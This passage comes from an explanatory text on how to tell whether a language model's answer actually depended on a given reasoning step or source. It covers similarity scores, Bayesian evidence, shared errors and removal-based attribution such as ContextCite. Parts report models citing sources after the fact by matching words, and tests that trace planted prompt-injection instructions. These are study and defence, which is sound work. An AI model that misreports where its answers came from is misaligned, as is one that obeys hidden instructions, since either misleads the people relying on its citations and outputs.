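A stricter comparison uses steps from another trace on the same question. The model answers the same prompt again, and the analyst scores the new trace's steps against the original answer. The model had not seen the new trace when it wrote that answer, so any resemblance must come from the prompt, the facts of the problem or the model's habits. Suppose 95% of steps from other shopping problems score below 0.62 against the answer, and 95% of steps from new traces on the same question score below 0.84 (both figures are invented). Then a step from the original trace that scores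 0.79 is plainly about this problem, but its resemblance to the answer is not unusual. Reporting only the comparison with other shopping problems would make the link between the step and the answer look far stronger than it is.

Someone who has only a transcript from a closed system may be unable to generate new traces from the same model. They can use a similar model instead, but its different phrasing will tend to lower the comparison scores, making the original step's score look stronger than it should. In that case it is fairer to call a high score only suggestive.

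The comparison texts should also match the candidate step in length, for the reason given above. A simple method is to cut spans from the comparison traces with the same number of tokens as the candidate. It also helps to match position, because the last few steps of a trace often state a result. In nearly every trace, they will therefore resemble the answer more than early steps do, regardless of which steps the model used.

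The top score in a trace also needs a correction, because it tends to rise with the number of steps. If each of $m$ unused steps has a probability $p$ of passing a threshold, and they pass or fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p=0.01$ and the 144 sentences of an average trace in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, the chance that at least one unused step passes the threshold is 76%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a threshold that only about one unused step in 2,800 passes, and few people will collect enough comparison scores to find it. Both figures also assume that steps pass independently, which they do not, because many steps in a trace repeat each other.

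It is easier to compare best with best. Take 99 new traces on the same question, each cut to the same number of units as the original, and record the top score in each. If 30 of those top scores are at least as high as the original's, the original ranks in the top 31 of 100, which is unremarkable. In general, with $N$ comparison traces of which $k$ do at least as well, the figure to report is

$$\frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

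where the added ones count the original trace. This handles repetition without any formula for it, since the comparison traces repeat themselves about as much as the original does. It also works for an analyst who tries several encoders or thresholds and keeps the most striking result, provided the comparison traces go through the same selection.

A similarity score can also be broken down into the contribution of each dimension, but the dimensions of a raw embedding are rarely interpretable. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses a statistical technique, independent component analysis, to find axes that people can interpret. The cosine is then a sum of contributions from these axes, and the paper derives the probability distributions needed to identify the statistically significant ones. For tracing, this could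 show whether a score comes mostly from money and shopping in general or from something narrower. But two texts about the same question will share significant axes anyway, so the method does not replace comparison traces.

### From a score to a probability

A step that beats 95% of the comparison steps does not have a 95% chance of having been the source. The comparison says how often an unused step scores that high. To get from there to the probability that this step was used, two more numbers are necessary: how often steps that the model did use score that high, and how plausible it was that the model used this one before anybody computed a score. Bayes' rule combines them. Write $U$ for "the model used this step", in the sense that the output depended on it, and $E$ for the evidence:

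$$\frac{P(U\mid E)}{P(\text{not }U\mid E)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid U)}{P(E\mid \text{not }U)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose the prior probability that the model used a step is 0.10, which means we expect it to have used about 14 sentences in a trace of 144. Suppose also that the probability of a high score is 0.6 if the model used the step and 0.3 if the step is on topic but the model did not use it. The likelihood ratio is then 2. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the new odds are 2 to 9, and the probability rises from 0.10 to 2/11, or about 0.18. Even after a high score, it is still more than four times as likely that the model did not use the step as that it did.

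Suppose the step and the output share a rare detail, such as an odd product code, that would have only a 0.01 probability of appearing in the output if the model had not used the step. If the probability of it appearing when the model did use the step is still 0.6, the ratio is 60, the odds become 60 to 9, and the probability that the model used the step is about 0.87. The table adds two variations, also with invented figures.

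| Evidence | Probability if used | Probability if unused | Ratio | New probability (prior 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high score | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| High score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Shared rare detail | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.87 |
| Shared rare detail that is also in the prompt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 |

In the top row, a low score lowers the probability only from 0.10 to 0.06, although people sometimes treat a low score as ruling out a step.

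The bottom row, which puts a number on the common-cause problem, matters more. However rare a detail is in the world, how much a match counts depends on the probability that the detail reached the output by any route other than this step. Anyone who claims a rare match should therefore search the rest of the context for the same detail before estimating the match's weight.

The 0.3 is the share of unused steps that score as high, taken from the comparison scores. Estimating the 0.6 requires a set of cases in which an experiment, such as removing the source and running the model again, has established what the model used. Such sets are scarce, so most analysts will have to guess. The prior is also partly a judgment. Guessing is tolerable when other values would give a similar answer, so it is worth redoing the calculation with some. If the probability of the rare detail in an unused case were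 0.05 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 12 and the final probability 0.57. If it were 0.001, the final probability would be about 0.985. Because the result depends so heavily on this probability, the analyst should report the assumed value with the conclusion.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the model used the step and if it didn't. Two unrelated rare details, each with a ratio of 60, have a combined ratio of 3,600, which is nearly conclusive. A high score from a second encoder adds much less than its own ratio suggests, because both encoders process the same two texts and respond to the shared vocabulary. A name and date that occur together in several sources should count as one detail.

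### Why shared errors prove more than shared truths

A rare detail is good evidence that the model used a step because the detail would be unlikely to appear in the answer otherwise. Correct content is usually poor evidence. If step 12 of a trace gives 17 × 23 = 391 and the answer contains 391, the match is almost no evidence that the model used step 12, because a model that redid the multiplication without using it would also get 391. If both contain 381, the match is much stronger evidence, because every correct derivation gives 391 but mistakes can give many different numbers.

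Scholars who edit ancient texts have relied on this asymmetry since the nineteenth century, in a method usually associated with the German philologist Karl Lachmann. The original of a Greek or Latin work is normally lost, so the editor has to work out which of the surviving handwritten copies descend from which. A mistake shared by two manuscripts probably came from a common ancestor or passed from one to the other, whereas a shared correct reading may simply have survived from the original in both, so it doesn't show a special connection between them.

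Editors count a shared mistake as evidence that two manuscripts are related only if two scribes were unlikely to make it separately. Scribes often skipped from one occurrence of a word to the next and left out the text between, so two of them could easily make the same omission without either having seen the other's copy.

The same caution applies to language models, perhaps more strongly, because two runs of one model share all their weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example about binary digits, the wrong answer of 20 comes from forgetting a leading zero. Many runs would make that mistake, so finding 20 in two places is weak evidence of copying. A less common wrong answer, such as 23, would be better evidence. We can estimate how common an error is from comparison traces. If 3 of 100 new traces on the same question contain the same wrong value, about 0.03 is a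 reasonable estimate for the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

Arbitrary details, even correct ones, can be evidence of where an output came from, just as errors can. Nothing in a problem requires a model to call an unknown quantity $q$, round to three decimals halfway through or list cities in a particular order, so the facts alone can't easily explain agreement on several such choices. Investigators can also plant details. Abbas and colleagues put false values into retrieved passages, creating errors that a model was unlikely to produce unless it had relied on the passage.

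Manuscript editors also use errors to work out which text was copied from which. A symmetric score like the cosine can't show this. If manuscript B contains all of A's mistakes and some of its own, B may be a copy of A. If A has a mistake that B lacks, and no scribe could plausibly have corrected it, then B did not come from A. This second inference works poorly for language models because they often correct mistakes in their sources, so an answer without a source's error may still have come from that source.

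### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

In autumn 2026, the question of whether one finding came from another, previously asked about transcripts, came up in the news. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and flagged a system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a known type of enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knew what the system does.

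Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had made the discovery first. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Irish Times, reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The dispute involves three questions that are easily confused: whether the findings overlap, whether the Copenhagen work could have reached Claude's search, and whether Claude found the system independently.

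Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check how much the two bodies of evidence overlap, because Mestre's is unpublished. Even a complete match would not show that either group had learned from the other, because both describe real viral DNA and two correct descriptions would agree anyway. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems", which makes separate discovery easier to believe. A shared mistake about where the repeats begin would be much stronger evidence of a connection than a shared correct description, however detailed.

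Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Mestre's concern that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Outsiders cannot check either statement. Mestre does not allege deliberate taking and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more plausible that existing scientific knowledge and human guidance played a larger role than Anthropic's description suggests. Sharing unpublished work with a company's model makes it conceivable that the information reached later models, which is a reason to ask whether it did, but falls well short of showing that it did.

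The best public evidence for independent discovery is about how the finding was made. In Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. They also link this behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence is far more direct than any comparison of the two findings could be. But it comes from Anthropic, and it explains how Claude noticed the repeats better than it rules out some earlier influence on where the agents looked.

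Even if Claude found the repeats with no help from Copenhagen, that would not show who found them first either. Mestre told The New York Times that the team had known of them for more than a year, which could still be true.

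## When similarity and actual use come apart

A similarity score can be misleading about whether a model's answer depended on an earlier step. The step may closely resemble the answer even though the answer would have been the same without it, or it may have changed the answer while sharing almost no content with it. Someone who can edit the text and rerun the model can often find out whether the step affected the answer, and searching the transcript is enough to catch some of the errors.

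### High similarity without use

The simplest reason a passage can resemble an output that did not use it is a shared topic. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) contains 3,008 school questions that ask whether one statement explains another. One pairs the fact that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture with the fact that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both are true and both describe what a part of the brain controls, but neither explains the other. If a model's reasoning trace mentioned the medulla and its answer was about the cerebellum, an encoder would probably give the two a high similarity score. Replacing the medulla sentence with a false one and letting the model continue would test whether the answer used it. If the answer about the cerebellum stays the same, it did not depend on what that sentence said.

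Common causes are harder to notice because they give the step and the answer the same specific details as well as the same subject. Models restate the problem so often that *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for labeling the parts of a trace and the links between them, has a separate label for steps that only copy or paraphrase earlier text. Step 1 of the pen trace is one of these. Suppose the answer had been "Dana bought 4 pens at 3 dollars each and gets 8 dollars in change." Step 1 would then score very high, although the model could have taken the number of pens and the price from the prompt. Deleting step 1 would not show whether the model used it, because the prompt contains the same information. Changing the price in step 1 to 5 dollars while leaving it at 3 in the prompt is more informative. If the answer still gives the price as 3 dollars, the model either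 relied on the prompt or noticed the mismatch and corrected it.

A step can also state the answer in other words without having helped the model reach it. Suppose the model had begun with "She'll probably get about 8 dollars back" and then done the arithmetic without using this guess. The guess would be the closest match to the answer in the trace. Changing it to "about 6 dollars" and having the model rewrite the rest would show whether the guess mattered.

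Long traces contain a lot of work that leads nowhere. Lee and colleagues used language models to label 1,260 traces, then looked at the steps that contained errors in the math and science traces of three reasoning models. Of these steps, 79.6% had no chain of links to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. The links record which steps appear to build on which, so the percentages describe the text rather than what the model used. Cosine similarity can't distinguish a dead end from work the model finished, because both are usually about the same problem and use the same vocabulary.

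### Citations that come after the answer

Many systems that answer from retrieved documents attach a citation to each sentence. A model can write what it already knows and then cite a passage that agrees, though readers take the citation as a record of where the sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In their example, a model has to name the capital of Germany. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model answering from memory might cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", and a reader could catch that. If it cites the document that names the capital, its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from there.

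Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to give cited answers. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase that it had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of a different document and asked again. The phrase alone adds no information, so if the citation moves to the altered document, the model is probably matching words. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

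Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control without the planted words. When they planted four words in a passage that the answer had not cited, the citation moved there in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the model, prompt and counting method all differed, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

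The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence in question, planting the words raised the citation rate by about 11 to 20 percentage points. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave rates of 79% to 90%, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. However, that rate was 100% without the planted words, because the test had selected passages that the model was already citing.

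In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, adding four words to a passage was enough to change a model's citation. The model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

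This result shows that the citation followed the wording, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the answer in the Ledger passage both times and only cited the wrong source. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the model may have been following the prompt's instruction to answer only from the passages, since the planted words were in the plot summary. They did not check by hand how often each explanation fits.

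Finding out where the answer itself came from requires changing the answer in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did. In one case, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model wrote 1037, which must have come from its training, but still cited two of the passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated this false date with citations that correctly identified its source.

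This test can overcount answers from memory if the original value is still visible to the model. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the values in the passages but not in their titles, so "2016" still appeared in the heading of an article about the Olympics. Correcting this cut the measured rate of answers from memory in one model from 18.7% to 8.2%. A model may also use a passage for a fact it could have produced without one. In that model, 220 of the claims contained a value that it could produce with no passages, and in 191 of them it followed the altered passage instead.

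Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism that produces citations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which made the model start a citation. Whether it did so depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors, although they had expected it to be. They conclude that the process that starts a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer.

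Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed whether the answers were correct, which is evidence that citing and answering are separate processes. In a harder task with several documents, though, strengthening these components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the two processes are not fully separate.

If a model chooses citations by matching names and phrases, its citations will tend to agree with similarity scores, which also respond to names and phrases. So a match between the model's citation and the highest-scoring passage should not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Training a model to give correct answers may not help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, and none moved its citations significantly less often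 than the original model. One moved them slightly more often on the web-based questions.

### Use without similarity

A computed value often doesn't appear again after the model has used it. In the pen trace, the answer contains the 8 but not the 12 used to compute it. Changing step 3 to "4 × 3 = 13" and having the model continue can reveal the connection. If the answer becomes 7, it depends on that step. If the model corrects the 13 back to 12, the test is inconclusive. A text search can also help if it traces one step at a time, because the 8 in the answer also appears in step 5, and the 12 in step 5 also appears in step 3.

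Planning sentences affect the answer by determining what the model does next. Suppose a trace contains "Let me check the units before I answer", and the model then converts a distance from miles to kilometers. The answer is a number of kilometers, but the planning sentence mentions neither the number nor kilometers. Rewriting the trace many times, with and without the sentence, would show how often the model converts the distance in each case.

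In the traces that Lee and colleagues labeled, reasoning models checked an intermediate step about 19 times per trace and a completed answer about 6 times. When a check led to an explicit correction, a language model judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrected ones as correct. The sentence that starts such a check may be the reason an answer is right, even though it can contain only the word "Wait."

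A model's misreading can also make its answer dissimilar to the source, although it did not in the museum example. Suppose a financial table has the row "Q3 (2.7)", where the brackets mean a loss, and the model writes "The company made a profit of 2.7 million dollars in the third quarter." The row has almost no text for an encoder to compare, so an optimistic paragraph elsewhere about future profits would probably score higher. Searching for "2.7" finds the row. If changing "(2.7)" to "(3.4)" changes the reported profit to 3.4 million, the row is the source of the error.

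Instructions about format or tone can affect every word of an answer. If the system prompt says to explain things as if to a ten-year-old, and a user asks about inflation, the model might write about a chocolate bar that costs more every year. The instruction and the answer have no subject in common. Having the model answer again without the instruction would reveal its effect, but only if the comparison covers things like sentence length and vocabulary. A comparison of meaning alone may show no difference, because both answers explain inflation correctly. An extreme case is training data that passes on a trait without containing anything related to that trait.

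### A direct test on human questions

*Backtracing* (Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well similarity finds causes when the output is something a person wrote. The task is to find the sentence in a mathematics lecture that led a student to ask a question, the sentence in a news article that made a reader curious, or the turn in a conversation that provoked an emotion such as anger. In one example, a lecturer says that projecting twice gives the same answer as projecting once, and a student asks whether this is still true after more projections. Standard search systems tend to return details about projection matrices, which are on the right topic but did not prompt the question.

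They measured similarity with a small sentence encoder and found that the sentence that prompted a question was often less similar to it than some other sentence in the same text. The gap was wide for lectures and conversations and narrow for news, where readers' questions are short and usually name the thing they ask about. The table shows how often each method's first choice, or one of its top three, was a correct sentence.

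| Method | Lectures (top 1 / top 3) | News (top 1 / top 3) | Conversations (top 1 / top 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0% / 3% | 6% / 21% | 11% / 31% |
| Embedding similarity | 26% / 40% | 49% / 75% | 1% / 37% |
| Embedding similarity, then a second model re-ranks the best five | 30% / 44% | 66% / 85% | 1% / 21% |
| Removal of each sentence, using GPT-J | 8% / 18% | 67% / 79% | 3% / 18% |
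| Asking GPT-3.5 | 15% / not measured | 67% / not measured | 47% / not measured |

In the best result on lectures, the top three suggestions included the right sentence 44% of the time. Since a lecture averages 526 sentences, this helps narrow a search, but it still misses more than half the time.

All six methods based on matching words or meaning scored exactly 1% on conversations, which is suspicious because it is well below random choice. The candidate set was the whole conversation, presumably including the emotional turn, so the methods may have matched that turn to itself. If so, these scores are weak evidence about similarity, and the lecture results are better evidence.

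Removing sentences did no better than similarity on lectures, but this is weak evidence against using removal to test a model's own output. The lecture test measured how much the probability of a student's question under GPT-J fell when a given sentence was removed, and GPT-J had not written the question. When a model wrote the output, the test can use that same model.

The correct answers for lectures are also human judgments. Two of the researchers marked the likely cause of each question, and they chose the same sentences for 70% of the 20 questions they both marked. The news labels are more direct, since readers wrote their questions as they read the article.

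### How well people can find the influential step

People often check a similarity link by reading the two passages and judging whether one seems to lead to the other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well such judgments work on reasoning traces. They collected 30 traces by having DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solve 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. They split the traces into sentences, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model generate a chosen later sentence again. They could not test the sentence just before the chosen one, because the model would have written the deleted sentence again.

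The models always picked the most probable token, so only the removal could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. Levy and colleagues counted a very low rating as influence and a very high rating as no influence, and discarded everything in between. A manual check of 200 sentences found no mistakes in these ratings.

Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read a trace up to the chosen sentence and picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Exactly one had. As a hint, they also saw how the replacement sentence began. They got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions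 where at least half the participants chose the same option, that option was right 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. In slightly shortened form, the trace begins:

1. Okay, James is doing sprints.
2. The problem says he runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 m.
3. I need to find the total for a week.
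4. Hmm, let me break this down step by step.
5. First, let's understand the components.
6. He does 3 sprints each session, 3 times a week.

The next sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5. Removing sentence 4 changed the meaning of the next sentence, and the model instead began "So first, maybe I should find". Removing sentence 2 did not change the meaning, even though sentence 2 is the obvious choice because it gives the same figure for the same thing. A similarity score would very likely pick sentence 2.

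The 60 meters was still in the prompt, however, so the model may have read the figure in sentence 2 the first time and in the prompt once sentence 2 was gone. Removing a sentence therefore tests whether the model needed it, not whether the model used the information in it. The participants may have been judging use, although the instructions asked about need. But a copy in the prompt does not always make a sentence unnecessary. In a problem about sheep in three cities, removing "Seattle has 20 sheep" changed the next calculation, even though the prompt and an earlier sentence both gave the number.

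Deterministic decoding also makes the test sensitive to near-ties between continuations. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of the original continuation from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises an alternative from 0.49 to 0.51, the model switches to the alternative and the test may count an influence. If the probability of the original falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the continuation stays the same and the test counts no influence, although the effect is much larger. Near-ties may explain some of the odder results. In a problem about buying glasses, removing the opening "Okay, let's see" made the model skip "Wait, is that right?" many sentences later and go straight to the total.

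The study also measured the effect on one later sentence, not on the final answer. Both models solved all the problems, so some of these influences may have affected only the order or wording of the work. In a problem about a dance class, removing "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led the model to start multiplying by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, and both methods give 4.

The participants did much worse on Qwen's traces (20.9%) than on DeepSeek's (37.8%), so the result depends on the model. With only 50 questions, a different selection could also have moved the 29% average by a few points. Even if people can do somewhat better than that, their agreement that a link looks right is weak evidence that one step changed another.

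Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch without human participants. They compared the links in their labeled traces with influence scores from Bogdan and colleagues' method, which blocks access to earlier sentences. On mathematics traces from one model, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few before it. Either the model does not use its steps the way the text suggests, or the scores are too noisy to show that it does. The second explanation is plausible too, since Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater distance between steps added noise.

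### Asking a language model to judge

An investigator could also ask a language model whether a step led to the answer. Liu and colleagues tested a related ability with their school questions. They asked 21 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, whether the second of two statements explained the first. When both statements were true, the best models scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Small models tended to reject explanations, while large ones accepted too many. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters accepted 12% of the real explanations and rejected 87% of the false ones, while a 70-billion-parameter version accepted 85% of the real ones and rejected only 64% of the false ones.

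The mistakes were related to similarity. When the second statement did not explain the first, the pairs that the model Phi-4-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, compared with 0.547 for the pairs it correctly rejected. When the second statement did explain the first, the pairs it accepted averaged 0.590 and the pairs it wrongly rejected averaged 0.553. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use similarity as a substitute for causal understanding.

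The data don't fully support that conclusion. The gap of 0.024 in similarity between the wrongly accepted and correctly rejected pairs is only about a third of the usual spread within each group. Liu and colleagues also ran their significance tests on artificial data built to match the reported averages, not on the original pairs. Real explanations were somewhat more similar than false ones overall, at about 0.586 against 0.555, so it would be reasonable for a judge to give similarity a little weight. The data do suggest that a model's wrong judgments tend to involve pairs that an encoder would also score highly. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models may do better.

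*CausalFlip* (2026), a newer benchmark for causal judgment, argues that a model still relies on spurious associations when it reasons in writing, because it predicts each step from the preceding text. But a model that judged every causal question correctly would also predict each step this way, so the way a model produces text doesn't establish what it has learned.

Even a perfect judge of explanations would assess only whether a step supports the answer, not whether the answer depended on it. Before relying on a model as a judge, an investigator should test it on cases where an experiment has already shown whether the answer depended on a given step. The cases should include dissimilar steps that changed the answer and similar steps that did not, because a judge that only follows similarity will get both wrong.

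## Removing sources from the prompt to test whether they were used

The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on a passage in the prompt is to delete the passage and run the model again. Suppose a visitor to an island asks an assistant when the last ferry leaves. The prompt contains a timetable that gives the last departure as 21:40, a note that the crossing takes 35 minutes, and a note that dogs travel free. The assistant answers, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40."

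### Leaving out one source at a time

Leave-one-out ablation deletes each source in turn, restores it before deleting the next, and records $\Delta$, the fall in the log-probability of the original answer. A program appends the original answer to the shortened prompt, and the model computes its probability in a single pass, without writing a new answer. If deleting the timetable lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.05, $\Delta$ is 2.89, while if deleting the note about dogs lowers it to 0.89, $\Delta$ is 0.01.

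Removing each source in turn takes one pass per source plus one for the full prompt, which can mean hundreds of passes when each sentence counts as a source. In one set of Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average article had 166 sentences and the longest had 872.

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) sped up leave-one-out in three ways. First, they reused the model's internal values for the text before each deletion, which stay the same because a language model reads from left to right. This saves about half the computation. Second, they deleted whole paragraphs, then tested single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. This works because a paragraph's score was usually close to the sum of its sentences' scores (correlation 0.97). Third, they used a small model to compute the scores for a large model's answer. Together, these methods made leave-one-out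 more than 300 times faster.

The third shortcut measures how much the small model, rather than the original, depends on each source. A small model may store fewer facts and so rely more on the prompt. A more cautious option is to use the small model only to discard unpromising sources, then score the rest with the original model. When Liu and colleagues kept the better-scoring half of the sources, they retained 90% of the important ones.

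### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once and works out each one's effect by regression. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random subset by keeping each source with probability one half. Write the subset as a list $v$ of ones and zeros, where $v_j=1$ means that source $j$ stays.
3. Have the model compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given only that subset and the question.
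4. Repeat this for, say, 32 subsets, and convert each probability to a logit, $\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$.
5. Find the weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ that best predict the logits:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

The weights are the attribution scores. The method converts probabilities to logits because a sum of weights can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes a logit of 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.01 becomes −4.6.

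In one example, the context has 98 sentences about Antarctica and ContextCite tests 32 subsets of them, so ordinary regression would have far more unknown weights than measurements. ContextCite instead uses LASSO, a sparse regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of subsets needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In the Antarctica example, 32 subsets were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer.

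Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that using 32 subsets of the sources takes 32 times as much computation as writing the response. The passes can run in parallel and be reused for every sentence in the response. To score a sentence, the program uses the probability of that sentence given the subset and the earlier part of the response.

They judge attribution methods with two measures. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

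$$\log p(R\mid C)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus \text{top }k)$$

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the scores predict the effect of removing arbitrary sets of sources. It adds up the scores of the sources in each of several random subsets, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response given each subset.

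Suppose a method gives the timetable a score of 3, the crossing note 1 and the dog note 0. It predicts 4 for the timetable with the crossing note, 3 for the timetable with the dog note, and 1 for the two notes without the timetable. If the actual probabilities are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.05, the predictions are in the right order and the linear datamodeling score is 1. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the score would be 0.5.

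### How similarity compares

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, embedding similarity, and several scores based on attention and gradients. On question answering and summarization with three small models from 2023 and 2024, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, even with 32 subsets. Average attention did nearly as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. The more elaborate attention and gradient scores did not beat the simple ones.

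The second measure put similarity at a disadvantage because unrelated texts can have a clearly positive cosine, so the sum of the remaining sentences' cosines partly reflects how many sentences remain. The top-$k$ drop is the fairer comparison because it depends only on the ranking, and similarity did worse on that measure too. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k=1$, because leave-one-out directly finds the source whose removal lowers the probability most.

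Newer removal methods have done better than ContextCite. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses earlier results to choose which subset of sentences to test next. It estimates each sentence's weight, with a margin of uncertainty, and mostly tests subsets of sentences that could plausibly matter. Pan and colleagues allowed each method 40 model calls per question on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Removing the new method's top sentence lowered the response's average log-probability per token by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for the older method SHAP, 0.429 for ContextCite and 0.024 for a random sentence.

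Raising the number of calls from 20 to 60 greatly improved SHAP's choice of top sentence on these questions but barely improved ContextCite's, although Pan and colleagues suggest that ContextCite's regression needs more samples. In a separate check of 200 questions, the top sentence chosen by Pan and colleagues' method had been marked as evidence by people 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. They did not test embedding similarity.

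In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) gave GPT-4o only the sentences most similar to the question and checked whether its answer matched the one it gave from the full text. They also had GPT-4o pick the sentences behind its own answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same, with 500 questions for each kind of text.

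| Sentences kept | Research papers | Wikipedia articles | HotpotQA | Contracts | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, 1% of the text | 19% | 17% | 12% | 23% | 9% |
| Most similar, 5% of the text | 46% | 41% | 35% | 39% | 24% |
| Most similar, 10% of the text | 78% | 69% | 55% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-4o's own choice | 65% | 77% | 79% | 71% | 76% |

The top row is too strict a test of similarity, because the medical texts averaged 891 tokens and 1% of that is about nine tokens, less than most sentences. The 10% row is more informative. In that row, similarity often finds what the model needs but misses something in roughly a quarter to a half of cases.

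Removing sources is most clearly useful when a source and an output share no content, as with prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions to the model in a web page or document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of them. It also ranked the instruction first in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. In one of the two exceptions, the instruction was to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, which changed only a small part of the response.

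In another test, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The researchers had planted an attack in the article, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the attack. An encoder would probably not have rated the sentence about the protester as similar to a refusal.

### When two sources state the same fact

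Now add a fourth source to the ferry prompt, an email from the visitor's hotel that also gives the last departure as 21:40. The probability of the answer might be:

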